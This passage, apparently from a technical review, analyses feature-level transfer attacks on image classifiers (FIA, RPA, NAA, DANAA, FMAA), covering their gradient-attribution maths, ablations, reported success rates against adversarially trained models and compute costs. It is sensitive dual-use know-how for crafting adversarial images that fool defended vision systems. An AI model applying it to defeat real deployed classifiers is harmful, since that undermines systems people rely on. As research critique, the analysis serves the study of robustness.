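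Their test of patch sizes is a better control than the comparison with FIA, because its simplest version already dims pixels at random. With Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate, they compared copies that used only single pixels with copies that alternated between sizes 1 and 3, among sizes 1, 3 and 5, or among all four sizes. Using all four sizes gave the highest success rate. This supports the use of patches, but it doesn't show whether larger patches help because they are large or because mixing sizes makes the copies more varied.

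*SMP-Attack* (Yang, Liu and Ming, 2025) provides an independent check. With ResNet-50 as surrogate, FIA averaged 78.1% and RPA 83.9% over ten convolutional targets, excluding the surrogate itself; five of the ten were adversarially trained. With VGG-19, the difference nearly vanished, at 92.3% for FIA and 93.0% for RPA over eleven targets, and FIA was ahead by a fraction of a point on the five robust ones. RPA's advantage evidently depends on the surrogate, and there is less to gain when the surrogate already transfers well. Yang and colleagues also timed the attacks at 2.74 seconds per image for FIA and 6.11 for RPA, about the increase expected from using twice as many copies.

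Yang and colleagues' own attack replaces the squares with irregular patches, made by a clustering algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour, so a patch tends to stop at an edge in the picture. One parameter sets the size of the patches and another sets how closely they follow the colours. FIA, which uses single pixels, and RPA, which uses squares, are special cases. When Yang and colleagues compared the patch types, the version that varied both size and shape transferred best. The complete attack averaged 86.8% from ResNet-50 on the same ten targets, three points more than RPA, but it also uses a shallower layer for its first step, so the gain can't be attributed to the patches alone.

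*Diversity Attribution* takes mixing further by cutting the image into blocks and applying different transformations to them, including FIA's pixel dropping, RPA's patch masks and Gaussian noise. With Inception-ResNet-v2 as surrogate, the average success rate over five ordinary targets was 82.2% for FIA, 84.1% for RPA and 90.6% for the mixture. Each transformation did worse than the mixture when applied alone to the whole image.

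## Weights from a path between a blank image and the input

FIA and the patch attacks damage their copies of the input at random, whereas NAA makes its copies by brightening a black image in equal steps until it becomes the input, then averages their gradients. Zhang and colleagues took this procedure from research on explaining classifiers, where it estimates how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. They adopted it because a gradient measured at a single point can miss an important neuron.

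### Neurons that have stopped responding

Suppose that a neuron with activation $a$ influences the model's output through

$$F(a)=1-\max(0,\,1-a).$$

The output rises with the neuron's activation $a$ until both reach 1, and then stays at 1. If $a$ is 2 on the clean image, the gradient there is 0, an effect called gradient saturation. The neuron still matters, since lowering $a$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. The example comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), and *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) repeats it to show why a gradient at the input is a poor measure of contribution.

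Averaging the gradient over the whole range from 0 to 2 fixes this. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the activation change of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in the output.

An attacker using the raw gradient would give this neuron a weight of 0, while one using the average gradient would give it 0.5. The average may also be a better guide to a different network. Suppose the target model has the same feature but saturates later, with $F(a)=1-\max(0,1-a/2.5)$. Its slope at $a=2$ is 0.4, which is closer to the surrogate's average slope of 0.5 than to its local slope of 0. Two networks could share a feature but differ in where it saturates, and an average over a long range depends less on the saturation point.

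The average can also mislead, because it describes what happens when the activation falls all the way to 0, which the attacker may not achieve within the perturbation budget. Lowering the activation from 2 to 1.2 has no effect on this surrogate, so the attack might waste part of its budget on neurons that are too saturated for the reduction to matter.

FIA takes its gradients from masked copies of the image rather than the original input. Zhang and colleagues describe it this way in their list of baselines, but elsewhere they object that FIA suffers from saturation because it uses the gradient on the original input. A weaker version of the objection holds. With a drop probability of 0.3, FIA's copies have 70% of the image's strength on average. If the neuron's activation scales with the brightness of the image, it falls from 2 to 1.4, which is still on the flat part. Random variation might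 push it below 1 in some copies. NAA's copies go down nearly to black, and about half of them would fall on the slope.

### Attributing the output to pixels, then to neurons

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan defined their method, integrated gradients, for the inputs of a network. It needs a baseline image $x'$ that stands for the absence of any content, and a black image is the usual choice. The images on the straight line between baseline and input are

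$$x_\alpha=x'+\alpha(x-x'),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

With $F$ as the model's output for the correct label, pixel value $i$ receives the attribution

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x_\alpha)\,d\alpha .$$

This is the toy calculation again: an average gradient multiplied by a change. Its main attraction is completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline:

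$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i=F(x)-F(x').$$

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus for path integrals, as *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) points out. It also guarantees a weaker property called sensitivity, which means that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the model's outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. Raw gradients lack this property, as the saturated neuron shows. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) notes that multiplying the raw gradient by the input doesn't help, because a saturated feature still gets zero.

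A feature attack needs attributions for hidden neurons, and *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) supplies them. The idea is to divide the same total differently. By the chain rule, the gradient of the output with respect to a pixel is a sum of contributions that pass through the neurons of layer $k$. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan collect the contributions that pass through one neuron $j$, over all pixels and along the whole path, and call the result the neuron's conductance:

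$$A_j=\sum_i (x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial f_{k,j}}(x_\alpha)\,\frac{\partial f_{k,j}}{\partial x_i}(x_\alpha)\,d\alpha .$$

If every route from the image to the output runs through the layer, the conductances of its neurons also add up to $F(x)-F(x')$. Zhang and colleagues treat this total as equal to $F(x)$ because they assume the output for a black image is close to zero. This is reasonable if the output is a probability, since a classifier with 1,000 classes usually gives any one label very little probability on a black image, but a logit may not be close to zero.

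### NAA's shortcut

Zhang and colleagues start from this exact formula and replace the integral with a sum over $n$ images, $x_m=x'+\frac{m}{n}(x-x')$. Two factors appear for each neuron at each step:

$$u_{j,m}=\frac{\partial F}{\partial f_{k,j}}(x_m),\qquad v_{j,m}=\sum_i (x_i-x_i')\frac{\partial f_{k,j}}{\partial x_i}(x_m),\qquad A_j\approx\frac1n\sum_{m=1}^n u_{j,m}\,v_{j,m}.$$

The first factor depends on the part of the network after layer $k$, and one backward pass computes it for all neurons. The second depends on the part before layer $k$. Zhang and colleagues compute it from a separate gradient for every neuron, which they estimate takes nearly a million gradient operations per step.

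To avoid this, they assume that the two factors have zero covariance along the path. The mean of a product then equals the product of the means:

$$\frac1n\sum_m u_{j,m}v_{j,m}=\left(\frac1n\sum_m u_{j,m}\right)\left(\frac1n\sum_m v_{j,m}\right).$$

The second mean is easy. The factor $v_{j,m}$ is the rate at which the neuron's activation changes as the image brightens, so its average over the path is simply the total change, $f_{k,j}(x)-f_{k,j}(x')$. The first mean is what Zhang and colleagues call the integrated attention:

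$$\mathrm{IA}_j=\frac1n\sum_{m=1}^n\frac{\partial F}{\partial f_{k,j}}(x_m).$$

The approximate attribution is the change in activation times the integrated attention:

$$A_j\approx\left(f_{k,j}(x)-f_{k,j}(x')\right)\mathrm{IA}_j .$$

#### When the covariance isn't zero

The two factors generally covary along the path because both depend on the same brightness. The argument for zero covariance is that the layers before and after $k$ are independent in most traditional networks. These layers do have separate parameters, but that does not make the covariance zero.

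A network with one input, one neuron and one output is enough to see the effect. Let the input go from 0 to 1, let the neuron's activation be $a=x^2$, and let the output be $F=a^2$. The output rises from 0 to 1, and all of that passes through the one neuron, so its attribution should be 1. The two factors are $\partial F/\partial a=2a=2x^2$ and $\partial a/\partial x=2x$. The exact formula gives

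$$\int_0^1 2x^2\cdot 2x\,dx=\int_0^1 4x^3\,dx=1,$$

and the approximation gives

$$\left(\int_0^1 2x^2\,dx\right)(1-0)=\frac23 .$$

The approximation leaves a third of the output unattributed, so it doesn't satisfy completeness. The missing third equals the covariance of the two factors, which is positive because both grow with $x$. If one grew while the other shrank, the approximation would attribute too much. In the saturation example, the two methods agree if the activation rises at a constant rate, because a constant has zero covariance with anything.

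The size of the error in a real network has to be measured. A simple test would be to add up the approximate attributions over a layer and compare the total with $F(x)-F(x')$. Zhang and colleagues argued for neuron attribution partly because it satisfies completeness, but their attack has this property only if the covariances are zero or happen to cancel.

#### The exact version is also cheap

The shortcut seems to have been unnecessary as a way of saving time. Nobody needs the gradient of every neuron with respect to every pixel. Only the weighted sum $v_{j,m}$ enters the formula, and that is the rate of change of the activation along the path, which the attacker can estimate by subtracting the feature maps of two neighbouring path images:

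$$A_j\approx\sum_{m=1}^n\frac{\partial F}{\partial f_{k,j}}(x_m)\left(f_{k,j}(x_m)-f_{k,j}(x_{m-1})\right).$$

This formula takes one forward and one backward pass per step, as NAA does, plus one extra forward pass for the baseline. In the example above, it gives 1.04 with 30 steps, while NAA's formula gives 0.70. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) derived the underlying equivalence four years before NAA, showing that a neuron's total conductance is the integrated gradient along the path that the hidden activations follow. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) treats conductance the same way.

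The approximation still has an advantage, because an attack needs a weight to multiply each neuron's activation, and the exact attribution is a contribution, not a weight. Converting it to a weight means dividing it by the neuron's total change in activation, and the result becomes very large when the activation is about the same at both ends of the path. The integrated attention is a plain average, so it doesn't need this division.

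Zhang and colleagues also argue that the independence assumption improves transfer, because weights that reflect the relation between the surrogate's earlier and later layers would overfit the surrogate. A target with the same earlier layers but different later ones would break that relation. This may be right, but none of their ablations uses the exact attributions for comparison. The ablations vary the layer, the number of steps and the treatment of positive and negative attributions. They cite the transfer from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 as partial support, but that result shows only that NAA works.

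### The same loss as FIA

The attack lowers the total attribution of the layer. In the report's notation, Zhang and colleagues minimize

$$\sum_j\left(f_{k,j}(x^{adv})-f_{k,j}(x')\right)\mathrm{IA}_j$$

with MI-FGSM, computing the integrated attention once before the first step and keeping it fixed. Expanding the bracket splits the sum in two:

$$\sum_j \mathrm{IA}_j\,f_{k,j}(x^{adv})-\sum_j \mathrm{IA}_j\,f_{k,j}(x').$$

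The second sum contains the activation on the black image, which is needed in the derivation to make the attributions add up. This sum doesn't depend on $x^{adv}$, so its gradient is zero and it can't affect any step of the attack. The remaining term is the weighted loss $\mathcal{L}$ that FIA minimizes, with $w_j=\mathrm{IA}_j$. MI-FGSM cancels the difference in scale between an average and a normalized sum.

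NAA and FIA therefore differ only in which images they use to average the gradient. Zhang and colleagues based their published code on FIA's, and its example commands average over 30 images, as FIA does. Both attacks disturb the same layers of Inception-v3, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-152. FIA uses copies of the input with random pixels deleted, which leaves about 70% of the original strength. NAA uses copies whose brightness rises in even steps from one thirtieth of the original to the full image, averaging 52%, and the method described in the paper involves no randomness.

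In practice, NAA's images may also be partly random. Zhang and colleagues say they implement the integrated attention by following SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over copies of an image with random noise added. Their printed algorithm has no noise term, and the paper doesn't give a noise strength. If the attack adds noise to the path images, it averages over both brightness and noise, so a gain over FIA can't be credited to the path alone.

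### The 2022 results

Zhang and colleagues followed FIA's protocol but drew their 1,000 images at random from the ImageNet validation set. These are some of their success rates, in percent:

| Surrogate | Target | MI-FGSM | FIA | NAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | 41.1 | 83.2 | 85.0 |
| Inception-v3 | ResNet-152 | 32.7 | 71.6 | 77.1 |
| Inception-v3 | Ens3 | 16.0 | 36.1 | 50.5 |
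| Inception-ResNet-v2 | Inception-v4 | 51.0 | 77.1 | 78.0 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | Adv-Inc-v3 | 25.3 | 63.8 | 64.9 |
| ResNet-152 | Inception-v4 | 47.5 | 81.6 | 85.0 |
| ResNet-152 | Ens-IncRes-v2 | 12.4 | 29.3 | 46.7 |

Ens3 is an Inception-v3 trained with adversarial images from an ensemble of three models. NAA beat FIA in all 32 transfer pairings, by an average of 2.9 points on ordinary targets and 10.6 points on adversarially trained ones. Several of the individual leads on ordinary targets are small enough to be sampling error.

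The lead on robust targets is impressive, but it depends on how well Zhang and colleagues ran FIA. Wang and colleagues, who introduced FIA, reported 43.9% from Inception-v3 to Ens3, using the drop probability of 0.1 that they recommended for robust targets. Zhang and colleagues got 36.1% for the same pair. They used different images, but that probably doesn't explain a gap of almost eight points, because the two papers' results on Inception-v4 are within half a point of each other.

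Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *DANAA*, ran both attacks again, with 15 steps instead of ten, when they proposed a successor to NAA. The three sets of figures for Inception-v3 as surrogate are as follows:

| Attack and year of the run | Inception-v4 | Adv-Inc-v3 | Ens3 | Ens-IncRes-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIA, 2021 | 83.5 | 54.5 | 43.9 | 23.5 |
| FIA, 2022 | 83.2 | 53.3 | 36.1 | 20.0 |
| FIA, 2023 | 79.1 | 54.8 | 43.1 | 23.2 |
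| NAA, 2022 | 85.0 | 61.5 | 50.5 | 31.5 |
| NAA, 2023 | 83.0 | 56.2 | 49.5 | 31.5 |

The 2022 run of FIA matches the original on the ordinary target and mostly falls short on the robust ones. The 2023 run does the reverse. Both results would make sense if Zhang and colleagues used a drop probability of 0.3 and Jin and colleagues used 0.1 against every target, while Wang and colleagues used one or the other depending on the target. This is a guess, since neither of the later papers gives the setting, and the small gap on Adv-Inc-v3 in 2022 fits it less well.

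Averaged over all four surrogates, NAA's lead also grew on ordinary targets, from 2.9 points in the 2022 run to 6.0 in the 2023 run, and shrank on robust targets, from 10.6 to 7.3. For attacks from Inception-v3 to Ens3, the lead dropped from 14.4 points to 6.4. NAA still led in every pairing, so baseline settings may explain part of the margin but probably not all of it.

Results for other baselines vary even more between the two papers. With ResNet-152 as surrogate and Inception-v4 as target, Zhang and colleagues measured a success rate of 84.1% for FDA, higher than FIA's 81.6%, while Jin and colleagues measured 9.2% for FDA. In Jin and colleagues' later run, FDA fooled even the surrogate only 26.2% of the time, compared with 89.1% in the earlier run, which suggests a fault in the later run rather than a weakness of FDA.

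#### Defended models

Zhang and colleagues also combined the attacks with PIM and DIM, which together form PIDIM. They then tested images from Inception-v3 against seven further defences. NAA averaged 57.9%, FIA 52.0% and MI-FGSM 40.1%. NAA's gains came mostly against defences that clean or distort the image before classifying it. Against random resizing and padding, for instance, NAA reached 46.8% and FIA 36.4%.

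The attacks had similar success rates against a network trained with PGD, a stronger form of adversarial training than the one used for Ens3: 46.8% for NAA, 44.9% for FIA, 42.6% for MI-FGSM and 41.8% for NRDM. Because such different attacks had similar rates, many of their successes may be images that the network would have misclassified anyway. The large gains on "adversarially trained models" in this literature come mainly from networks of the Ens3 type.

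### Testing the attributions

The version of NAA in the results table treats all attributions alike. Zhang and colleagues also defined a more general loss, in which positive and negative attributions pass through separate functions $f_p$ and $f_n$, and a factor $\gamma$ sets how much the negative ones count:

$$\mathrm{WA}=\sum_{A_j\ge 0} f_p(A_j)-\gamma\sum_{A_j<0} f_n(-A_j).$$

Here $A_j$ is the approximate attribution for the current adversarial image, so it changes during the attack while the integrated attention stays fixed. With linear functions and $\gamma=1$, the expression reduces to the plain sum of attributions. With any other setting, the black-image activation matters again, because it helps determine whether an attribution is positive and how large it is.

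Zhang and colleagues varied $\gamma$ first. The success rate rose as $\gamma$ increased to 1 and fell beyond that, so they conclude that positive and negative attributions are equally important. This supports raising the neurons that work against the label as well as lowering the ones that support it. A positive attribution isn't quite the same as a positive feature, though, because a neuron with a positive weight has a negative attribution if its activation is lower on the current image than on the black one.

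They then tried five functions for each side: logarithm, square root, linear, square and exponential. A square or an exponential concentrates the attack on neurons with large attributions, and a logarithm or a square root shifts it towards small ones. To see this, differentiate the loss with respect to one activation. For a positive attribution the result is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{WA}}{\partial f_{k,j}(x^{adv})}=f_p'(A_j)\,\mathrm{IA}_j ,$$

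so each function multiplies the neuron's weight by its own slope. For the square, the multiplier is $2A_j$. For a plain logarithm it is $1/A_j$, which cancels the integrated attention almost completely and leaves a weight that depends only on its sign and on the distance between the current activation and the black-image activation.

Linear functions on both sides worked best. Zhang and colleagues read this as evidence that large and small attributions are equally important. Neurons still have unequal weights in the linear version, because the integrated attention differs from neuron to neuron, but those weights don't depend on the size of the attribution. Every variant that let the attribution influence the weights did worse than the linear version, which used only the averaged gradient. This makes it hard to credit NAA's success to accurate attribution, as Zhang and colleagues do.

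The remaining test varied $n$, the number of path images. With Inception-v3 as surrogate, transfer improved as $n$ increased, and Zhang and colleagues chose 30 to balance transfer against computing time. At $n=1$ the only image on the path is the clean one, so apart from any added noise the weights are the raw gradients that Wang and colleagues had found inferior. The improvement with $n$ therefore confirms that averaging helps, but it doesn't show whether a finer path helps because it captures saturated neurons better or because averaging more gradients reduces noise. Comparing the average over 30 noisy copies at full brightness with the average over 30 noisy copies along the path would separate the two explanations.

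Some interpretability researchers also criticize the straight path from black. *Investigating Saturation Effects* examines the common intuition that the steep part of the path, where the output changes, dominates the total. If the output is already flat at a quarter of full brightness, three quarters of the path images lie in the flat region, and any irregular gradients they produce count as much in the average as the others. *Integrated Decision Gradients*, as its subtitle indicates, aims to compute attributions where the model makes its decision.

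### An adversarial path

In DANAA, short for double adversarial neuron attribution attack, Jin and colleagues replace the straight line. Their path starts at the clean image and follows the surrogate's gradient, with random noise at each step. In the notation used here, with $\eta$ for the learning rate and $z_t$ for Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$x_{t+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{x_t+\eta\cdot\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x F(x_t)\right)+z_t\right\}.$$

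At each point on the path, the attacker computes the gradient with respect to the feature map and adds it to a running sum. This sum replaces the integrated attention in NAA, and the rest of the attack is similar. The update as printed moves up the gradient of the network's output, so the path is adversarial only if "output" means something that increases as the classification gets worse, such as the loss. Jin and colleagues don't say this, but their final attack step has a plus sign where NAA has a minus, which is consistent with this reading.

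DANAA uses a curved path because it could pass through images more relevant to the attack than the darkened copies of the input that NAA uses. Measuring the gradients near the clean image makes some sense, since the perturbed image will end up there. The theory is weaker. Jin and colleagues repeat the zero-covariance assumption and state that the attributions add up to the network's output. The second claim was approximately true for NAA because its path began at a black image with an output near zero. DANAA's path begins at the clean image, so the exact attributions add up to the change in output between the clean image and the end of the path. This doesn't affect the attack, because the activations at the start of the path are fixed and drop out of the gradient as before. DANAA therefore uses the same weighted loss, with weights computed from a different set of images.

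With Inception-v3 as surrogate, DANAA improved on NAA for every target:

| Target | FIA | NAA | DANAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 79.1 | 83.0 | 86.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 71.8 | 74.7 | 80.3 |
| Adv-Inc-v3 | 54.8 | 56.2 | 64.4 |
| Ens3 | 43.1 | 49.5 | 55.4 |
| Ens-IncRes-v2 | 23.2 | 31.5 | 33.1 |

Jin and colleagues report an average improvement of 7.1% over NAA on adversarially trained targets, and 7.3% when both attacks also use PIM and DIM.

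#### Mostly noise?

The settings make it doubtful that the adversarial direction contributes much. Jin and colleagues chose a learning rate of 0.0025 and a noise standard deviation of 0.25, so the random part of a step is typically a hundred times as large as the directed part. Directed moves can add up if the gradient keeps its sign, while random ones partly cancel, but the total effect of the noise is still much larger. Over 30 steps, for example, the directed part could move a pixel by at most 0.075, while the noise would spread it by about 1.4 if nothing limited it.

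Clipping limits the noise. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 16 is about 0.063, and the noise alone would exceed that in four out of five draws. If the code follows the printed algorithm's clipping, most pixels in a path image end up at the upper or lower limit of the budget, and chance largely determines which. DANAA's weights would then come from averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image at full brightness, with a slight adversarial drift.

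The ablations vary the learning rate and the noise separately. Jin and colleagues tried learning rates of 0.25, 0.025, 0.0025 and 0.00025, and 0.0025 gave the highest success rate on nearly all targets. Making the directed step as large as the noise therefore lowered the success rate. A run with a rate of zero would have shown more cleanly what the adversarial direction adds. Without one, the best available measure is how much lower the success rate is at 0.00025 than at 0.0025.

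The tests covered only noise deviations between 0.2 and 0.4, so they don't show how an adversarial path would perform without noise. Within that range, more noise tended to help against ordinary targets and hurt against adversarially trained ones. FIA, which deletes random pixels, showed much the same pattern, with lighter masking working better on robust targets. The two patterns probably have the same cause, which is that both attacks benefit from averaging over random damage and the best amount of damage depends on the target.

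### Integrated gradients on pixels

Some related attacks compute integrated gradients on the pixels instead of a hidden layer and use them as a direction in which to change the image. These include TAIG, from *Transferable Adversarial Attack Based on Integrated Gradients* (2022), and MIG, from *Transferable Adversarial Attack for Both Vision Transformers and Convolutional Networks* (2023). With a black baseline, the factor $x_i-x_i'$ is never negative, so an attack that uses only the sign of the attribution is using the sign of the average gradient along the path. NAA similarly uses the average gradient without the activation change. Working on pixels means the attacker doesn't have to choose a layer, which is convenient when the surrogate and target have very different architectures. The MIG paper reports better transfer across transformers and convolutional networks, and shows an example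 in which the attack moves the attributions of two transformers away from the main object in similar ways. *Improving Integrated Gradient-based Transferable Adversarial Examples by Refining the Integration Path* finds that earlier attacks of this type transfer poorly because they adopt the interpretability method too naively. Its attack, MuMoDIG, replaces the single straight line with several varied paths and requires each to be monotonic, so that pixel values don't move back and forth between baseline and input.

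## Weights recomputed while the attack runs

FIA, NAA and closely related attacks compute their weights before the first step and keep them fixed. By the last step, the image may have changed by the full perturbation budget, and the neurons that support the correct label may differ from those that supported it on the clean image. The Feature-Momentum Adversarial Attack (FMAA) of He et al. therefore computes a new weight map at every step and blends it with the earlier ones. FMAA beat FIA on almost every target they tried, but it also averages about ten times as many gradients, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from updating the weights.

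### How a weight map goes out of date

At step $t$, an attack with fixed weights $w$ computes the pixel gradient

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(x_t^{adv})=D_k(x_t^{adv})^{\top}\,w ,$$

where $D_k$ is again the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. The attacker recomputes $D_k$ at every step, so the derivatives for the layers up to $k$ are always current. Only $w$, which depends on the layers after $k$, can go out of date.

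Suppose, as an invented example, that the logit of the correct label is the larger of two activations, $l=\max(a,b)$, with $a=3$ and $b=2$ on the clean image. The gradient there is 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second. The attacker can remove three units of activation in total, divided between the neurons in proportion to their weights. If the weights stay fixed, all three units come off the first neuron. The first unit lowers the logit from 3 to 2, and the other two have no effect because the logit then depends on the second neuron. If the attack recomputes the weights as it runs, it switches neurons whenever the other activation becomes larger, so both activations and the logit end up near 1.

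FIA never updates its weights, but averaging over masked copies gives it some protection against this. In some copies, the mask may reduce the first activation below the second. If that happens in a fifth of them, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the activations fall to 0.6 and 1.4, and the logit ends at 1.4, a better result than a single gradient would give.

However, the goal is transfer, not a low logit on the surrogate, and weights that are too up to date can hurt transfer. If the attacker recomputes the raw gradient at every step and uses it as the weight map, every step, not only the first, is identical to a step of MI-FGSM on the logit itself. The feature attack is then an ordinary attack on the output, with the same tendency to overfit. FMAA differs because it uses masked copies of the image and keeps a memory of earlier maps.

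Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) raise a related objection to fixed weights. They argue in *Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)* that existing feature attacks amount to one step along the direction of feature importance, however many steps they take in pixel space.

### Momentum on the weight map

At each step, FMAA makes $N$ masked copies of the current adversarial image and averages the gradients of the correct label's logit over them:

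$$G_t=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\partial\, l(x_t^{adv}\odot M_i,\,y)}{\partial f_k(x_t^{adv}\odot M_i)} .$$

It then scales this map to unit length in the $L_1$ norm and adds it to a running sum, which starts at $\beta_0=0$:

$$\beta_{t+1}=\lambda\,\beta_t+\frac{G_t}{\|G_t\|_1}.$$

The rest works as in FIA. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ uses the running sum $\beta_{t+1}$ as its weights, and MI-FGSM takes one step to reduce this loss. He et al. use 30 copies, ten steps, a perturbation budget of 16, a pixel momentum of $\mu=1$ and a feature momentum of $\lambda=1.1$.

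Their printed algorithm omits the masks that the text adds. The paper gives cross-entropy as an example of the function whose gradient supplies the weights, but this can't be right if the attack descends, as the algorithm does. A positive cross-entropy gradient marks a neuron that hurts the correct label, so lowering that neuron would make the classification more secure. The descent step requires the label's logit or a similar score, as in FIA.

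FMAA thus has two momentum terms. The one in MI-FGSM adds up directions in which to change the pixels, and the new one adds up weights for the neurons. To see the difference, write $\hat G_s$ for the scaled map from step $s$ and expand the running sum. The pixel gradient at step $t$ is

$$D_k(x_t^{adv})^{\top}\sum_{s=0}^{t}\lambda^{t-s}\,\hat G_s .$$

Feature momentum multiplies every old map by the current derivatives, whereas pixel momentum alone would sum the products $D_k(x_s^{adv})^{\top}\hat G_s$, in which both factors come from step $s$. If the features were a linear function of the pixels, $D_k$ would never change, and adding feature momentum would only change the proportions in which the same maps contribute. In a real network, $D_k$ changes with the image, so feature momentum can apply old weights to features that the surrogate now computes differently.

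#### Old maps count more than new ones

The choice of $\lambda=1.1$ is strange for a method meant to cure outdated weights. A factor above 1 gives older maps more influence than newer ones, and the map from the clean image gets the most. Since every map enters the sum at the same scale, its share follows directly from $\lambda$. At the tenth step the shares are as follows:

| $\lambda$ | Share of the first map (%) | Share of the newest map (%) | Effective number of maps |
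|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 50 | 3.0 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 10 | 10.0 |
| 1.1 | 14.8 | 6.3 | 9.3 |
| 1.5 | 33.9 | 0.9 | 4.8 |
| 4.0 | 75.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 |

The last column is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. It gives the number of equally weighted maps that would average out independent fluctuations just as well.

He and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.5, with Inception-v3 as surrogate and four targets, two of them adversarially trained. The success rate on every target rose at first and later fell, and values between 1.0 and 1.5 worked best. This test is more useful than the comparison with FIA because the two ends of the range are close to the two pure strategies. The attack uses only the newest map at $\lambda=0$ and mostly the first one, much as FIA does, at $\lambda=4$.

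The decline at high $\lambda$ is expected if weights go out of date, and the low success rates at low $\lambda$ suggest that fresh weights aren't enough by themselves. But the effective number of maps also peaks at $\lambda=1$, so an attack that benefited only from averaging more gradients, regardless of how recent they were, could produce much the same curve. Running the attack at $\lambda=2/3$, which the published grid doesn't include, would help to distinguish the two explanations. By the formula above, this setting averages over as many effective maps as $\lambda=1.5$ (4.8) but favours recent maps instead of old ones, so it should have a higher success rate if recency matters.

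#### Heavy masking first, light masking afterwards

FMAA deletes pixel values with probability 0.4 at the first step and 0.1 at the other nine. In an ablation that varied both probabilities between 0.1 and 0.5, a high first value with a low later one did well against both ordinary and robust targets. He et al. suggest that the randomness from the first step carries over into later ones, so light masking is enough there. The weights are consistent with this, since the heavily masked first map keeps the largest share to the end. FMAA also uses the same schedule for every target, whereas an attacker using FIA has to guess whether the target is adversarially trained.

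Middle layers again worked best in the ablations. With Inception-v3, attacking Conv_4a and Mixed_5b together was among the best combinations. In that network, FMAA uses only Conv_4a and FIA only Mixed_5b.

### How much better the images transfer

The averages that He and colleagues report for ordinary models include the surrogate itself, where nearly every attack succeeds. Leaving it out gives the following success rates in percent, averaged over eight ordinary targets and five adversarially trained ones:

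| Surrogate | FIA, ordinary | FMAA, ordinary | FIA, adversarially trained | FMAA, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 74.5 | 84.5 | 46.6 | 53.3 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 74.1 | 84.3 | 48.0 | 66.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 88.3 | 93.0 | 75.0 | 79.4 |
| VGG-16 | 95.5 | 97.4 | 90.6 | 92.8 |

FMAA helps most with the two surrogates from which FIA transfers badly, and adds about two points with VGG-16, where there was little left to gain. It also fools the surrogate more often, with a success rate of 97.0% on Inception-ResNet-v2 compared with 89.1% for FIA. FMAA thus improves on both the surrogate and the targets, although FIA's lower success on the surrogate had looked like a result of overfitting less.

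Part of the gain with Inception-v3 may come from the change of layer. But both attacks use the same layer with Inception-ResNet-v2, and the gain on ordinary targets is just as large, so the layer is probably not the main explanation.

The 19-point lead on adversarially trained targets should be treated with more caution. In this run, FIA images from Inception-ResNet-v2 fooled Adv-Inc-v3 53.6% of the time and FMAA images 74.5%, a lead of 21 points. The NAA paper reported 63.8% for FIA on the same pair of models, using a different set of images. Against that figure, FMAA's lead would be 11 points.

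Computing more gradients doesn't always help this much. The VIM baseline also computes many gradients per step, because it adjusts the pixel gradient at every step by comparing it with the average gradient at random points around the current image. With Inception-v3 as surrogate, VIM averaged 58.9% on the eight ordinary targets, below FIA. VIM may compute a different number of gradients from FMAA, and it attacks the output loss, but its result shows that repeated local averaging alone isn't enough to reach 84.5%.

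He and colleagues also attacked four surrogates at once: VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152. On the five adversarially trained targets, FMAA averaged 95.9%, DIM 92.3% and FIA 89.3%. FIA did slightly better with VGG-16 alone, at 90.6%, whereas FMAA gained three points from the additional surrogates. It isn't obvious why FIA got worse. The four networks' features have different scales, and a fixed weight map might balance them badly once the attack has changed the image, but nobody seems to have tested this.

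Input transformations help FMAA in some cases and hurt it in others, much as they do FIA. On Ens-IncRes-v2, the hardest target, FMAA with Inception-v3 as the surrogate had a success rate of 27.9%, slightly above FIA's 26.2%. Adding PITIDIM raised FMAA's rate to 62.9%. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, adding PITIDIM lowered the success rate from 88.6% to 70.8%.

### The cost of recomputing

FIA computes one gradient for each of its $N$ masked copies and one for each of its $T$ steps, so it needs $N+T$ in total. An attack that makes a new map at every step needs $N$ gradients for the weights each time and one more to change the image. With $N=30$ and $T=10$, the totals are

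$$N+T=40\qquad\text{and}\qquad NT+T=310 .$$

FMAA needs 310 gradients, almost eight times as many as FIA. In its published settings, the attack draws 30 copies at every step, including the first, and only the drop probability changes. The common estimate of $NT$, or 300, leaves out the gradients for the ten image steps.

A weight gradient takes longer to compute than an image step, which increases FMAA's running time relative to FIA's. A weight gradient requires a forward pass through the whole network and a backward pass from the output down to layer $k$, while an image step only passes through the layers up to $k$. If layer $k$ lies a third of the way through the computation, and a backward pass takes as long as a forward pass over the same layers, FMAA takes about nine times as long as FIA.

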